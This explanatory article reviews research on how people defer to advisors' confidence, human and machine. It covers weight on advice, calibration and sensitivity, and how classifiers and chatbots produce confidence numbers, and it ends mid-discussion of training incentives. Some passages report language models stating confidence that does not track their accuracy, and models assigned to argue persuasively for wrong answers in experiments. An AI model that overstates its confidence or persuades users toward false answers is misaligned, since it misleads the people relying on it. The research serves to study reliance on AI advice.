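# How machine probability outputs differ from human advisors' confidence, and what that means for deference

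## What are advisor confidence and machine probability?

Advisor confidence is how sure a human advisor appears to be that their advice is right. Advisors express it through their words ("I'm certain"), their tone of voice, how fast they answer, and sometimes a number, as when a doctor says a diagnosis is 80% likely to be right. A machine probability is a number between 0 and 1, or the equivalent percentage, that a computer system attaches to an answer. An image classifier can output 0.92 for "pneumonia", and a chatbot can write that it is about 90% sure.

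A doctor's percentage and a machine's look the same on a screen. Psychologists have studied human advisors' confidence for decades, and their best-known finding is that people follow advisors who sound sure. How far a person should follow a machine's percentage is a question about deference, which means adopting an advisor's probability as one's own. For example, someone who thinks the chance of rain is 30% defers if they hear an advisor say 70% and then believe 70% themselves.

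### The advice experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one laboratory design, the judge–advisor system, in which the "judge" is the advisee, who receives the advice and makes the decision. *Trust is a two-way street* (Haran and Weisel, 2025) explains that the advisee usually answers a question, sees an advisor's recommended answer, and then gives a final answer, which may differ from the first. Researchers often pay for accuracy, so the advisee has a reason to use good advice. *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) explains that, instead of using a live advisor, many experimenters show answers from earlier participants or write the advice themselves, which lets them control its properties.

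The standard measure is weight on advice, the share of the distance to the advice that the advisee covers:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an advisee guesses that a jar holds 100 coins, the advisor says 140, and the advisee settles on 110. The advisee has moved 10 of the 40 coins toward the advisor's estimate, so the weight on the advice is 10/40 = 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, settling on 120 gives 0.5, and adopting 140 gives 1. The same arithmetic works on probabilities, where full deference is a weight of 1.

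The formula can give scores below 0 or above 1. An advisee who moves away from the advice and ends at 90 scores −0.25, and one who moves past it to 150 scores 1.25. Haran and Weisel follow the common practice of resetting such scores to 0 and 1. If the first estimate already equals the advice, the denominator is zero and researchers drop the case, which happened about 1% of the time in Haran and Weisel's experiments. Woo objects that the dropped and reset cases may be informative, for instance when agreement makes an advisee overconfident.

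People usually move less than halfway toward an advisor's estimate. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, showed 50 participants photographs of a glass full of coins, together with advice that was always 20% off the true number, and found a mean weight of 0.24. In a later study, they found that participants who believed the advisor was a trained expert gave the advice a weight of 0.51, compared with 0.20 for a novice. Woo puts the typical shift across the literature at 20 to 40%. Shifting this little is a poor use of advice if the advisor is about as good as the advisee, because the average of two independent guesses tends to be more accurate than either one.

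Weight on advice can be calculated only when answers are on a numerical scale. Many decisions made with a machine are yes-or-no, such as whether a tumour is malignant. For these, Woo compares how the advisee's own confidence changes when the advisor agrees and when the advisor disagrees. If it rises by 10 points on average after agreement and falls by 15 after disagreement, the advisor's influence is 10 − (−15) = 25 points.

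### The confidence heuristic

The confidence heuristic is the tendency to take an advisor's expressed confidence as a sign of accuracy. Paul Price and Eric Stone reported the classic evidence in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). Students read the forecasts of two fictional financial advisors, who judged how likely each of a series of stocks was to rise. One advisor's probabilities were about right and the other's were too extreme. According to Wake Forest University's account of the experiments, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), both advisors called the same number of the 24 stocks correctly, but two thirds of the participants would rather have hired the overconfident one. Most also judged that advisor more knowledgeable.

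In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) measured how far advice moved people's estimates, which a preference for one of two advisors does not show. They also varied whether people could learn if the advisor had been right. In their second study, 377 people guessed the weights of five strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. An invented advisor, who had supposedly seen full-body pictures, gave a ten-pound range for each weight and a confidence level. Confident advisors averaged 95% and unconfident ones 30%. Regardless of confidence, each advisor was either right about all five strangers or wrong about all five. After each guess, a third of the participants learned whether the advisor had been right, a third learned nothing, and a third could give up one of the lottery tickets they earned for accuracy to find out.

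Among the people who learned nothing, confidence decided almost everything. Confident advisors got a weight of 0.93 and unconfident ones 0.60, while the advisors who were always right did no better than those who were always wrong (0.77 against 0.79). Free feedback changed the picture. Accurate advisors then got 0.82 and inaccurate ones 0.53, and the remaining effect of confidence was too small to distinguish from chance. (All these weights are well above the usual 20 to 40%, probably because the participants believed that the advisor had seen a better picture.)

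The results are more worrying for the group that had to pay for feedback, since checking an advisor usually isn't free. People again relied more on a confident advisor than an unconfident one (0.77 against 0.54), and they also checked the confident one less. Given five chances to buy feedback, they bought it 0.63 times on average with a confident advisor and 1.58 times with an unconfident one. So a high number can increase reliance while making people less likely to discover that the confidence was unjustified.

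The heuristic can still be sensible. Sah and colleagues point out that in earlier experiments, advisors expressed their real confidence, which tended to go with accuracy, and earned money when the advisee was right. Advisees do well to listen to confidence under those conditions. Outside the laboratory, the link between confidence and accuracy is often weak, and some advisors inflate their confidence to persuade.

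Not everyone uses the heuristic. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. People who scored low took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while people who scored high tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation looked highly predictable. When advisors made several forecasts, participants also took variation in confidence as a sign of expertise, so an advisor whose confidence varied more could look more expert despite being less confident on average. The experiments covered financial advice, product performance and sport. They weaken the claim that people always trust the most confident advisor, but they don't overturn the average tendency to do so.

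An advisor's self-confidence also differs from their certainty about the event. An advisor can say without hesitation that the Chicago Cubs have a 57 percent chance of winning. *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, an article from the University of Chicago's business school, describes experiments in which Gaertig and Simmons varied the two separately. In line with the older work, participants thought better of advisors who seemed confident. When a system shows only a percentage, the reader cannot tell whether 57 percent describes the game or how reliable the system's estimate is.

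### Calibration and sensitivity

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the answers turn out to be right. A perfectly calibrated advisor is right on 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence, and the same holds at every other level the advisor uses. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so no single outcome can show that 80% was the wrong probability to give.

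Sensitivity is how well confidence separates an advisor's right answers from the wrong ones, whatever its overall level. An advisor who says 80% every time and is right 80% of the time has perfect calibration but zero sensitivity, because their confidence is the same whether they are right or wrong. A second advisor, who says 95% on half the cases and 65% on the other half and is right at those rates, is also perfectly calibrated and right 80% of the time overall, but is more useful. If an advisee working alone is right 75% of the time on both kinds of case, following the first advisor everywhere gives 80% accuracy. Following the second advisor on the 95% cases and their own judgement on the rest gives (95 + 75)/2 = 85%.

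A third advisor with the same accuracy might say 99% on the easy half and 90% on the hard half. This advisor is overconfident but still more confident on the easier cases, so anyone who keeps records can learn to read 99% as 95% and 90% as 65%. No such translation helps with the advisor who always says 80%. Poor calibration with good sensitivity is therefore easier to correct than good calibration with poor sensitivity.

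Researchers use "calibration" to mean different things. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) measure calibration by comparing average confidence with average accuracy. They measure sensitivity, which other researchers call "resolution", by the correlation between confidence and accuracy from trial to trial. Sah and colleagues use "calibration" for the relation between confidence and accuracy, which is closer to sensitivity. When they write that advisees care about calibration, they mean that advisees reward advisors who are confident when right and hesitant when wrong.

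Zonca and colleagues also tested whether people can use such properties once they know them. Across two experiments, 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, gave their confidence, saw the judgement and confidence of one of seven computer-generated advisers, and then made a final decision. Two of the advisers matched the participant's own accuracy and average confidence and differed only in sensitivity, the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which was about 0.7 for one and about 0 for the other. Participants adjusted to the different advisers but fell well short of a Bayesian model that made the best possible use of the same information. They gave their own view too much weight and did not consistently apply what they knew about an adviser correctly on individual trials. These errors persisted even when participants were told each adviser's properties, so people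 may not make full use of a sensitive confidence number even when they know it is sensitive.

### How a machine produces a confidence number

Five quite different numbers go by the name of a machine's confidence.

The oldest is the classifier score. A classifier is a prediction model that sorts inputs into categories, such as X-rays into "pneumonia", "fracture" and "neither". For each input it computes one raw number per category, and a fixed formula turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1:

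score for category i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )

Raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 become scores of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model learns to produce the raw numbers through training, which adjusts it over many labelled examples to reduce a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the score it gave the correct label. On average, this penalty is lowest when the scores equal the true frequencies, which is the reason for reading a score as a probability. But the formula produces scores that add up to 1 for any input. If the X-ray classifier is given a photograph of a bicycle, it still produces three scores, and one of them may be high.

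A recalibrated score is a classifier score corrected to reflect how often similar scores were right in the past. Engineers compare the model's scores with the outcomes of labelled cases that it did not train on, then fit a rule that converts scores into observed frequencies. If the model was right on only 80% of the cases that it scored near 0.95, the rule turns 0.95 into 0.80. The equivalent for a human advisor would be an assistant who had observed years of consultations and replaced each "I'm certain" with the rate at which such statements had come true.

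Language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce text one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, using the same formula as a classifier with a very large number of categories. Some developers can read these probabilities, but chatbot users seldom see them. The probabilities measure how likely each piece is to come next, which is only loosely related to the chance that a claim is true. If a model splits its probability evenly between "Holland" and "the Netherlands", each gets only 0.5, even though both names refer to the same country. Longer answers also get lower probabilities because the word probabilities are multiplied together, so a sentence of ten words at 0.9 each comes to about 0.35. Word probabilities best match the chance that an answer is correct when the answer can only be one short symbol, such as a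 letter in a multiple-choice test.

Stated confidence is a probability that a language model writes in its reply when a user asks how sure it is. Of the five, it is closest in form to what a human advisor does, and the one the public is most likely to see. The model generates "90%" piece by piece, like any other text, and often with some randomness, so the same question may produce 90% once and 80% the next time. The figure need not equal the probability that the model computed for the words of its answer, although training can bring the two closer. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, note that current models sometimes express confidence that does not track their accuracy, and that some become more confident as tasks get harder, whereas people typically become less confident.

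The last number doesn't require the model to report its confidence. A developer asks a language model the same question, say, twenty times, lets the wording of the replies vary by chance, and counts how many give the same answer. If fourteen replies give 1912 as the date, the agreement is 0.70. A person or another program has to decide which replies count as the same answer, which is easy for dates and hard for paragraphs of advice. Agreement measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that has learned a popular misconception can repeat it in all twenty replies.

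Each of these compares differently with a human advisor's confidence. There is little reason to ask whether a count of repeated answers reflects a motive to impress, but it is reasonable to ask this about a sentence that a company has trained its chatbot to write. A fixed classifier gives the same image the same score every time, while a chatbot's stated confidence may shift when the user rewords the question. An experiment in which people saw recalibrated scores is therefore weak evidence of how they would, or should, treat a chatbot that writes "I'm 95% sure".

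### Two questions of transfer

Whether the findings on human confidence apply to machines is really two questions. The first is about behaviour, and asks whether people respond to a machine's confidence as they respond to a person's. For example, would the gap between 0.93 and 0.60 in Sah and colleagues' experiment reappear if the advisor were a program? In *Advice from artificial intelligence*, Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024) coded 120 articles to compare advice from people with advice from AI, and found that some patterns carry over and some do not. There is less evidence on the newest systems. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes it as unclear how far confidence, in oneself or in the advisor, governs reliance on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

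People may assume that a machine is more confident than a human advisor even when neither gives a number. In seven experiments by Colombatto and Fleming, participants watched a person and an artificial agent make choices and guessed how confident each was. They attributed more confidence to the artificial agent when the two behaved identically, which the researchers traced to participants' existing beliefs about its abilities. A reader who sees a machine report 80% may therefore have expected a higher figure, or have expected a lower one from a person.

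The other question is whether people should respond to the two alike. Experiments on advisees cannot settle this alone, because advisees' behaviour does not show whether the advice deserved to be followed. The participants who moved 93% of the way towards a confident stranger were sensible if confident strangers are usually right, and reckless if they are not. Several background facts justify listening to a confident person, including that people often have some sense of when they are guessing and that they may face consequences for a confident mistake. Each of these facts needs checking again when the advisor is a machine, which may also offer substitutes that no person has, such as a record of a hundred thousand earlier predictions.

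People can give advice more or less weight than it deserves. They might ignore a recalibrated score that deserves a weight near 1, or adopt a stated confidence that has no sensitivity to whether the advisor is right. A hospital could show by experiment that its radiologists follow a classifier's 0.9 as readily as they follow a colleague who is sure, but it would still have to count how many of the 0.9 cases turned out to be pneumonia to find out whether the score deserves that trust.

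## Do people respond differently to advice and confidence from a machine?

Researchers can test this by giving two groups the same answers, leading one group to believe they came from a person and the other to believe they came from a program. If the groups respond differently, their beliefs about the source must be responsible. Some of these experiments measure how confident people think the advisor is, and others measure how closely people follow the advice. People could judge a machine to be more confident than a person without following it any more closely.

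### Confidence that people infer from identical behaviour

Colombatto and Fleming mostly studied perceived confidence. In their first experiment, 113 people looked at pairs of squares of black-and-white visual noise and picked the square that also contained a faint striped pattern. The software adjusted the pattern's visibility until each person was right about 60 to 75% of the time. Participants then watched two agents, a robot and "another participant", do the same task, and after each choice they guessed the agent's confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

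The researchers paired each observer with one of 20 people who had done the task earlier, and generated both agents' choices from that person's accuracy and response times at each level of difficulty. The robot was therefore designed to be no faster or more accurate than the person. Observers still rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46.

Observers attributed more confidence to quick answers, and more to correct answers on easy trials than on hard ones. They attributed less confidence when an agent got an easy trial wrong. People's own confidence follows the same pattern, since a mistake on an easy problem is easier to notice. Beyond these effects, observers attributed extra confidence to the robot. This extra confidence was greatest at the start of a block of trials and shrank as people watched, so part of it seems to come from an expectation that weakens with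 experience.

Later experiments changed the task, the origin of the behaviour and the description of the machine:

| Experiment | Task | Origin of both agents' behaviour | Description of the machine | Confidence attributed to machine | Confidence attributed to person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the hidden pattern | Earlier human participants | Robot | 54 | 46 |
| 2 | Find the hidden pattern | Neural network | Robot | 64 | 52 |
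| 3 | Find the hidden pattern | Neural network | Computer algorithm | 57 | 48 |
| 4 | Pick the country with the larger (or smaller) population | Earlier human participants | Computer algorithm | 63 | 59 |
| 6 | Name the emotion on a face | Earlier human participants | Computer algorithm | 70 | 70 |

Experiment 3 is the cleanest of these because it dropped the pictures of the agents, so only the label differed. The gap was still 9 points, though it was smaller for general knowledge and absent for emotions.

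The emotion result hides an effect of order, with people attributing more confidence to whichever agent they watched second. Those who watched the algorithm first attributed more confidence to the person (73 against 69), and those who watched the person first attributed more to the algorithm (71 against 67). Colombatto and Fleming suggest that people judge agents relative to each other, and report that some participants were surprised by the other people's choices. The explanation may be simpler. Attributed confidence rose during each block of this experiment, and an upward drift would favour whichever agent came second.

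Experiment 7 tested whether people attribute extra confidence to AI because they believe it is more accurate. Participants watched two algorithms make choices and saw after each choice whether it was right. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. In a second phase without feedback, both were right 65% of the time, but participants attributed a confidence of 59 to the algorithm that had done better before and 55 to the other. So people think an agent is more confident if they believe it is more accurate. However, both agents were algorithms, and the 4-point difference is less than half the size of the gaps between machine and person on the same task. Colombatto and Fleming think a general tendency to see AI as confident probably adds to the effect of beliefs about accuracy.

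Participants never saw a confidence number from any of these agents, so they had to infer all of this. The results don't show how people treat a machine that displays 60% or 95%.

### Following the same advice under different labels

In Experiment 5, 52 people did the pattern task, saw which square another participant or a computer algorithm had chosen, and could then change their answer. The advice differed from their answer on 36% of trials, and they switched on 30% of those. The odds of switching were about four times as high when the advice came from the algorithm (a coefficient of 1.37 in a logistic model). An increase of that size would raise a 20% chance of switching to 50%.

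Colombatto and Fleming measured perceived confidence and advice-taking in separate groups of people, and the advice in Experiment 5 carried no sign of confidence beyond the choice itself. Their results therefore don't establish that people followed the algorithm because it seemed more confident. People may have believed that algorithms are better at finding patterns in noise, and that belief could have raised both measures independently.

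Earlier research had found both "algorithm aversion", the tendency to punish algorithms more than people for their mistakes, and "algorithm appreciation", the tendency to prefer an algorithm's advice from the outset. Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, expected appreciation but found no significant difference. In the experiment, 118 Berkeley students answered multiple-choice questions from 25 academic subjects, gave a probability for each option, and then saw an answer generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 language model. The survey randomly described the advisor as an "AI chatbot" or an "expert". Among students who saw the answer without any reasoning, the weight on advice was about 0.33 under the chatbot label and 0.03 lower under the expert label. The standard error was 0.06, so the true difference could plausibly be about 0.1 in either direction.

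Zhang's result may not conflict with Colombatto and Fleming's, because the two experiments compared the machine with different people. An expert is a stronger competitor than an anonymous fellow participant, as Wang and Du's comparison of experts and novices showed. People could trust a chatbot as much as an expert and still trust it more than a stranger. The claim that people trust machines more than people therefore means little unless it specifies which people.

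Zhang's result is also old, from sessions held in April 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. In an exploratory analysis, students who had used chatbots more gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from a chatbot, by about 5 percentage points for each step up in past use. This didn't happen when the advice was labeled as coming from an expert. If familiarity raises reliance, a repeat today could come out differently.

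The gap was larger in a study using word puzzles. In *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter (2022) gave 154 people problems from the remote associates test, which asks for a word that links several others. After giving a first answer, participants saw advice attributed either to an algorithm trained on similar problems or to the consensus of other people. They changed their answers 31% of the time after the algorithm's advice and 18% of the time after the crowd's.

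The raw figures overstate the label's effect. The counts that Bogert and colleagues report imply that, before seeing any advice, about 59% of answers were right in the algorithm group and about 73% in the crowd group. People with a wrong first answer have more reason to switch. Among wrong first answers, the switching rates are about 68% in the algorithm group and 60% in the crowd group. An effect remains in the researchers' own model, which controls for whether the first answer was right, among other things, and still gives the algorithm group nearly twice the odds of switching. The starting gap also accounts for their finding that people with algorithmic advice were less likely to end up with the right answer (67% against 80%), since both groups improved by about the same amount, 7 or 8 points.

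### The same stated confidence under two labels

None of the results so far test whether people respond to a machine's confidence as they do to a person's. The most direct test would be to show people the same advice with the same percentage, tell half of them that it came from a person and half that it came from a machine, and vary whether the percentage is high or low. Varying the percentage matters as much as varying the label. The confidence heuristic is about the gap between the weights people give to high-confidence and low-confidence advice, and an experiment that compares only the labels cannot detect a change in that gap. Suppose that people give a person's advice a weight of 0.6 when it comes with 90% confidence and 0.3 when it comes with 60%. If the weights for a machine's advice are 0.7 and 0.4, people trust the machine more but respond to its confidence in the same way. If the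 weights are 0.5 and 0.5, people are ignoring the machine's percentage.

In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) came close to this design. They recruited over 1,100 people online and asked them to choose between two answers, such as which of two cities a photograph showed or whether a Reddit post was sarcastic. Participants placed a marker on a slider that ran from "Definitely" one answer to "Definitely" the other, which recorded both their answer and how sure they were. They then saw an advisor's marker on the same scale and could move their own.

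The advice was the average response of about 50 earlier participants, which the researchers sometimes shifted by a fifth of the scale towards or away from the right answer. An icon showed whether the advice supposedly came from a person or a computer. The researchers told everyone that the source was 80% accurate. Both labels therefore came with the same expression of confidence and the same claimed accuracy.

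People were more likely to respond to AI advice than to human advice when dating paintings, recognising cities and predicting incomes, but more likely to respond to human advice on sarcasm. This matched what participants believed. About two thirds thought an AI would do better than the average person on each of the first three tasks, and 80% thought the average person would do better on sarcasm. The pattern also fits Colombatto and Fleming's finding that the extra confidence disappeared for emotions.

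Among people who did move their marker, however, the distribution of weights was similar for both labels. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that people first decide whether to use advice at all, and then decide how far to move. The label affects the first decision much more than the second. They report similar results for dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion.

If this is right, a machine's expressed confidence works much like a person's once someone has decided to listen. But participants saw confidence as a position on a slider, and people may take a number like "87%" more literally. Telling participants that both sources were 80% accurate also removed one of the main reasons to treat them differently. And comparing the overall weight participants gave advice under each label doesn't show whether moving the advisor's marker from "fairly sure" to "definitely" had the same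 effect for both.

Bogert and colleagues presented advice as a probability, a direct suggestion, or an option to buy advice. In all three formats, people changed their answers more often when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, so using a probability didn't remove the label's effect. The comparison groups high and low probabilities together, so it can't show whether people responded more strongly to high ones.

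### Conversations with a language model

Unlike a marker on a slider, a chatbot can argue for its advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how far people rely on such an advisor and whether they notice when it is bad. In four experiments, participants answered 30 tricky two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

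The researchers told the language model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" model always argued for the right answer, an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer, and a "mixed" one was right half the time. In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the participant's first answer, and the main measure was how often participants switched to its answer.

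In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the last conversation, they adopted the helpful model's answer 95% of the time, the mixed model's 80% and the unhelpful model's 61%. In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the corresponding figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. These students rated the unhelpful model as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they adopted its answers about as often.

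Those questions were ones that the students had been unsure about, which makes persuasion easy. The third experiment removed this advantage by using, for the last conversation, the question that each of 420 students had answered correctly with the most confidence. The model always argued for the wrong answer. It also assigned people at random to get feedback or not:

| | Helpful track record | Unhelpful track record |
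|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

People learned which model to distrust when they received feedback. Without it, they followed the unhelpful model slightly more than the helpful one, though the difference could be due to chance. Participants in Sah and colleagues' study also needed feedback to tell good human advisors from bad ones, so feedback seems to matter in much the same way for human and machine advisors.

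Each hint was a single message, labelled as coming from "the LLM Assistant" (large language model), that stated only the answer. Overall, hints persuaded people 17% of the time and conversations 42%. Much of a chatbot's influence therefore comes from its arguments, and a machine probability shown without arguments may have much less influence.

Only the fourth experiment included human advisors. Jones and colleagues recruited people online and paired some of them, with one person trying to persuade the other of an assigned answer. Other participants talked to a newer model, GPT-5, and everyone got feedback. Across all conversations, participants ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's answer 65% of the time. The gap was present in the first conversation, before either advisor had a track record. When the advisor disagreed with them in that conversation, participants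 adopted the model's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time.

This comparison of actual human and model advisors reveals little about how people react to an advisor being a machine, because the researchers called both "an advisor" and didn't tell participants which kind they had. The two also wrote very differently. The model's typical message was about four times as long, and the model used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for people. When arguing for a correct answer, human advisors made a false statement in 35% of conversations and the model in 5%. Some human advisors also argued poorly because they had to defend answers they had just rejected.

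Participants' guesses about whether their advisor was a human or an AI offer a rough check on whether that belief affects deference. Of those who talked to the model, 94% recognised it as an AI. Those with a human advisor guessed at chance, with 53% thinking the advisor was an AI, and they followed the advice about equally often whichever they believed (51% and 47%). In this group, believing that the advisor was a machine made little difference by itself. But participants formed these beliefs themselves rather than being assigned them, and the group was too small to rule out a modest effect.

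A good track record helped the model much more than human advisors. In the last conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded 90% of participants, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. The figures for human advisors were 51% and 45%. Jones and colleagues offer two explanations. People may expect a machine to be consistent and so treat its past accuracy as a better guide to its future accuracy, or the human advisors may have explained even correct answers so badly that they got little credit for them. The second explanation wouldn't apply to an advisor that gives only a number, so the two explanations lead to different predictions for a classifier with a published record.

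People also started out trusting the model. In the preregistered test, a perfect record didn't make it significantly more persuasive than it was in the first conversation, but mistakes made it less persuasive. Someone who uses a new chatbot and can't check its answers will probably rely on it heavily from the start.

### Effects on people's own confidence

An advisor can change how sure people are as well as what they answer. In the first of Jones and colleagues' experiments, students' confidence on the final question rose from 21% before a conversation with the model to 76% after it, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

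Showing a confidence score can have a similar effect. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict from details such as age and occupation whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 alongside a classifier that showed its own prediction and confidence score, then 40 more alone. In the middle stage, the classifier was right 80% of the time and its confidence also averaged 80%, so its confidence was about right on average.

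In the middle stage, participants' average confidence moved about 0.4 standard deviations closer to the classifier's. When they went back to working alone, the gap was still about 0.3 standard deviations smaller than at the start. Their accuracy stayed at around 64% throughout, so a participant whose confidence rose from 65% towards 80% would have become overconfident, even though the machine's 80% was justified.

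The classifier's role made no significant difference, whether it advised the participant, worked as an equal partner or made the final decision itself. When participants were told after each prediction whether they had been right, their confidence changed less, and in the last stage it was no longer reliably different from its starting level. Every participant worked with the classifier in the middle stage, so there was no group that made all 120 predictions alone for comparison. Some of the change could therefore be the result of practice, although practice is unlikely to explain all of it because confidence changed more without feedback.

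Li and colleagues review experiments in which two people worked on a task together and saw or heard each other's confidence. Their confidence also became more similar, regardless of who was more accurate, and the effect could last after they separated. The experiment with the classifier had no human partners, so it can't show whether people's confidence moves further towards a machine's than towards another person's.

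Still, a fixed classifier can't adjust its confidence to its user's, as a human partner can. Suppose that one person is usually 60% sure and their partner is usually 80% sure. If each adjusts to the other, they might both end up near 70%. A fixed classifier that averages 80% stays at 80%, so any convergence has to come from the person. If the classifier were overconfident, its users would tend to pick up its overconfidence without ever reducing it.

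Chatbots are less rigid than classifiers. Across Jones and colleagues' experiments, a model that had to defend a false answer gave it up in 11% of conversations with participants who initially disagreed, and in under 3% with those who initially agreed. It gave up a correct answer only once in 1,467 conversations. GPT-5, the newer model, never conceded in 702 conversations, while human advisors conceded about 6% of the time. These figures show that users can also influence chatbots, to a degree that depends on the model. They only cover changes of answer, so they don't show that a chatbot's stated confidence moves towards its user's.

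One-sided drift in confidence causes problems for any team that lets its more confident member decide. Li and colleagues used this rule in one version of their experiment, where a participant and a classifier each gave an answer. The classifier was right 80% of the time and participants about 64%, so the rule works best if participants are less confident than the classifier when they are likely to be wrong. If participants' confidence rises towards 80% on all cases while their accuracy stays the same, they will overrule the classifier more often when it is right.

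## Does a machine have a motive to sound sure?

People often discount a salesperson's confidence because the salesperson gains by sounding sure. Advisors have a similar incentive, since two thirds of Price and Stone's participants preferred to hire the overconfident advisor. Whether a machine has anything like this incentive depends on how its developers trained it and on who profits from the number it displays.

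### Advisors who inflate their confidence

In *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* (2021), Van Zant tested whether advisors exaggerate their confidence on purpose and whether they stop when clients punish them for it. In the first of four experiments, 216 online workers saw a year of monthly prices for each of ten real stocks and predicted whether the next month's price would reach a reference level. They also gave the chance, from 50% to 100%, that each prediction was right. Half worked in private. The other half acted as advisors, and a partner saw their stated confidence before deciding whether to pay to see the prediction. Advisors earned a ticket in a $50 raffle each time the partner paid.

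The partner was really a program that imitated an earlier group of clients' choices, adjusted to make overconfidence a losing strategy. After the first round, each extra point of confidence in a wrong prediction cut the advisor's odds of being hired next time by 5%, while extra confidence in a right prediction brought no benefit. Advisors saw the stock's price and the partner's decision after every round.

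Average confidence across both groups was 81%, but only 53% of predictions were right. Advisors were more overconfident than people working in private by about a third of a standard deviation, and the gap persisted in the tenth round. People working in private became less confident after a wrong prediction and advisors did not, although this difference was just short of statistical significance. Ten rounds of noisy feedback is not much to learn from, so more rounds or clearer punishment might still have reduced the advisors' overconfidence.

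The second experiment suggests that the exaggeration was deliberate. Its 362 participants first advised a partner about five stocks and then judged the same stocks in private, where they earned more by reporting their real confidence. Some stated the chance that they could accurately say what a stock would do, and others stated the chance that the stock would do it. Advisors inflated their confidence only with the first wording, which draws attention to their own competence. They lowered it in private, which they would not have done if they had come to believe the higher figure.

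A third experiment counts against another explanation, that advisors exaggerate to help clients, who find confident advice more informative. It used the wording that had produced the inflation, and the inflation disappeared when advisors no longer earned anything by being hired. In the fourth, people who guessed strangers' weights gave narrower ranges in public than in private only if they would earn more by seeming expert, and the effect was small. Van Zant also surveyed 94 professional advisors in fields such as finance, law and sales. When convincing someone of their expertise affected their job or pay, 37% admitted conveying more confidence than they knew was justified, compared with 16% when it didn't.

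However, motive explains only part of human overconfidence. Participants in the second experiment remained far too sure of themselves in private, even though honest reporting paid better. A machine with no motive to impress could still be badly overconfident for other reasons.

### Why a classifier gains nothing by exaggerating

Log loss is the penalty that developers usually use to train a classifier. Suppose that among X-rays that look alike to the model, a share p show pneumonia, and that the model reports a probability q for each of them. The penalty is −ln q when the patient has pneumonia and −ln(1 − q) when the patient does not, so the expected loss is

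L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

To find the lowest point, take the slope of this curve:

L′(q) = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q)

The slope of the expected loss is zero when p(1 − q) = q(1 − p), which simplifies to q = p. It is negative for any lower q and positive for any higher q, so the expected loss is lowest when the reported probability q equals the true probability p.

With p = 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.61. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.76, because it lowers the loss slightly on the seven cases in ten that are pneumonia and raises it much more on the other three. Understating the probability also raises the average loss, to 0.69 for a report of 0.5.

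Some reasonable-looking rules don't reward honest reports. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability q and is paid q dollars if the event happens and 1 − q dollars if it doesn't. If the event's probability is 0.7, the expected payment is 58 cents for reporting 0.7, 66 cents for 0.9 and 70 cents for 1. The forecaster therefore earns the most on average by claiming certainty about whichever outcome is more likely. Rules that reward honest reports are called proper scoring rules. They include log loss and the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the report and the outcome. Van Zant used a version of the Brier score to pay for the private judgements.

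Log loss doesn't depend on whether a score impresses a doctor, and a fixed classifier gives an X-ray the same score whether or not the person reading the score is about to buy the product. In this respect, the classifier is like Van Zant's private forecasters rather than the advisors.

The result concerns the average penalty on the training cases, so it doesn't ensure that training finds the best scores or that pneumonia is equally common at another hospital. Large classifiers can also become overconfident by fitting their training cases too closely. Even well-calibrated scores may not be useful. A model that can't tell one X-ray from another minimises its loss by giving every patient the overall rate of pneumonia, so its scores are perfectly calibrated but have no sensitivity.

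The company that sells the classifier can also change the scores before anyone sees them. Raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 produce a top score of 0.67. If an engineer doubles them to 4, 2 and 0, the top score rises to 0.87, but the classifier's answer stays the same.

### How human ratings can reward sounding sure

Developers also use log loss in the first stage of training a language model, where it rewards honest probabilities for the next piece of text. If the model reads "I'm" and then produces "90% sure", log loss has trained it to match how often writers use that figure in such a place, not how often those writers are right. If writers exaggerate their confidence, a model that imitated them perfectly would exaggerate as often as they do.

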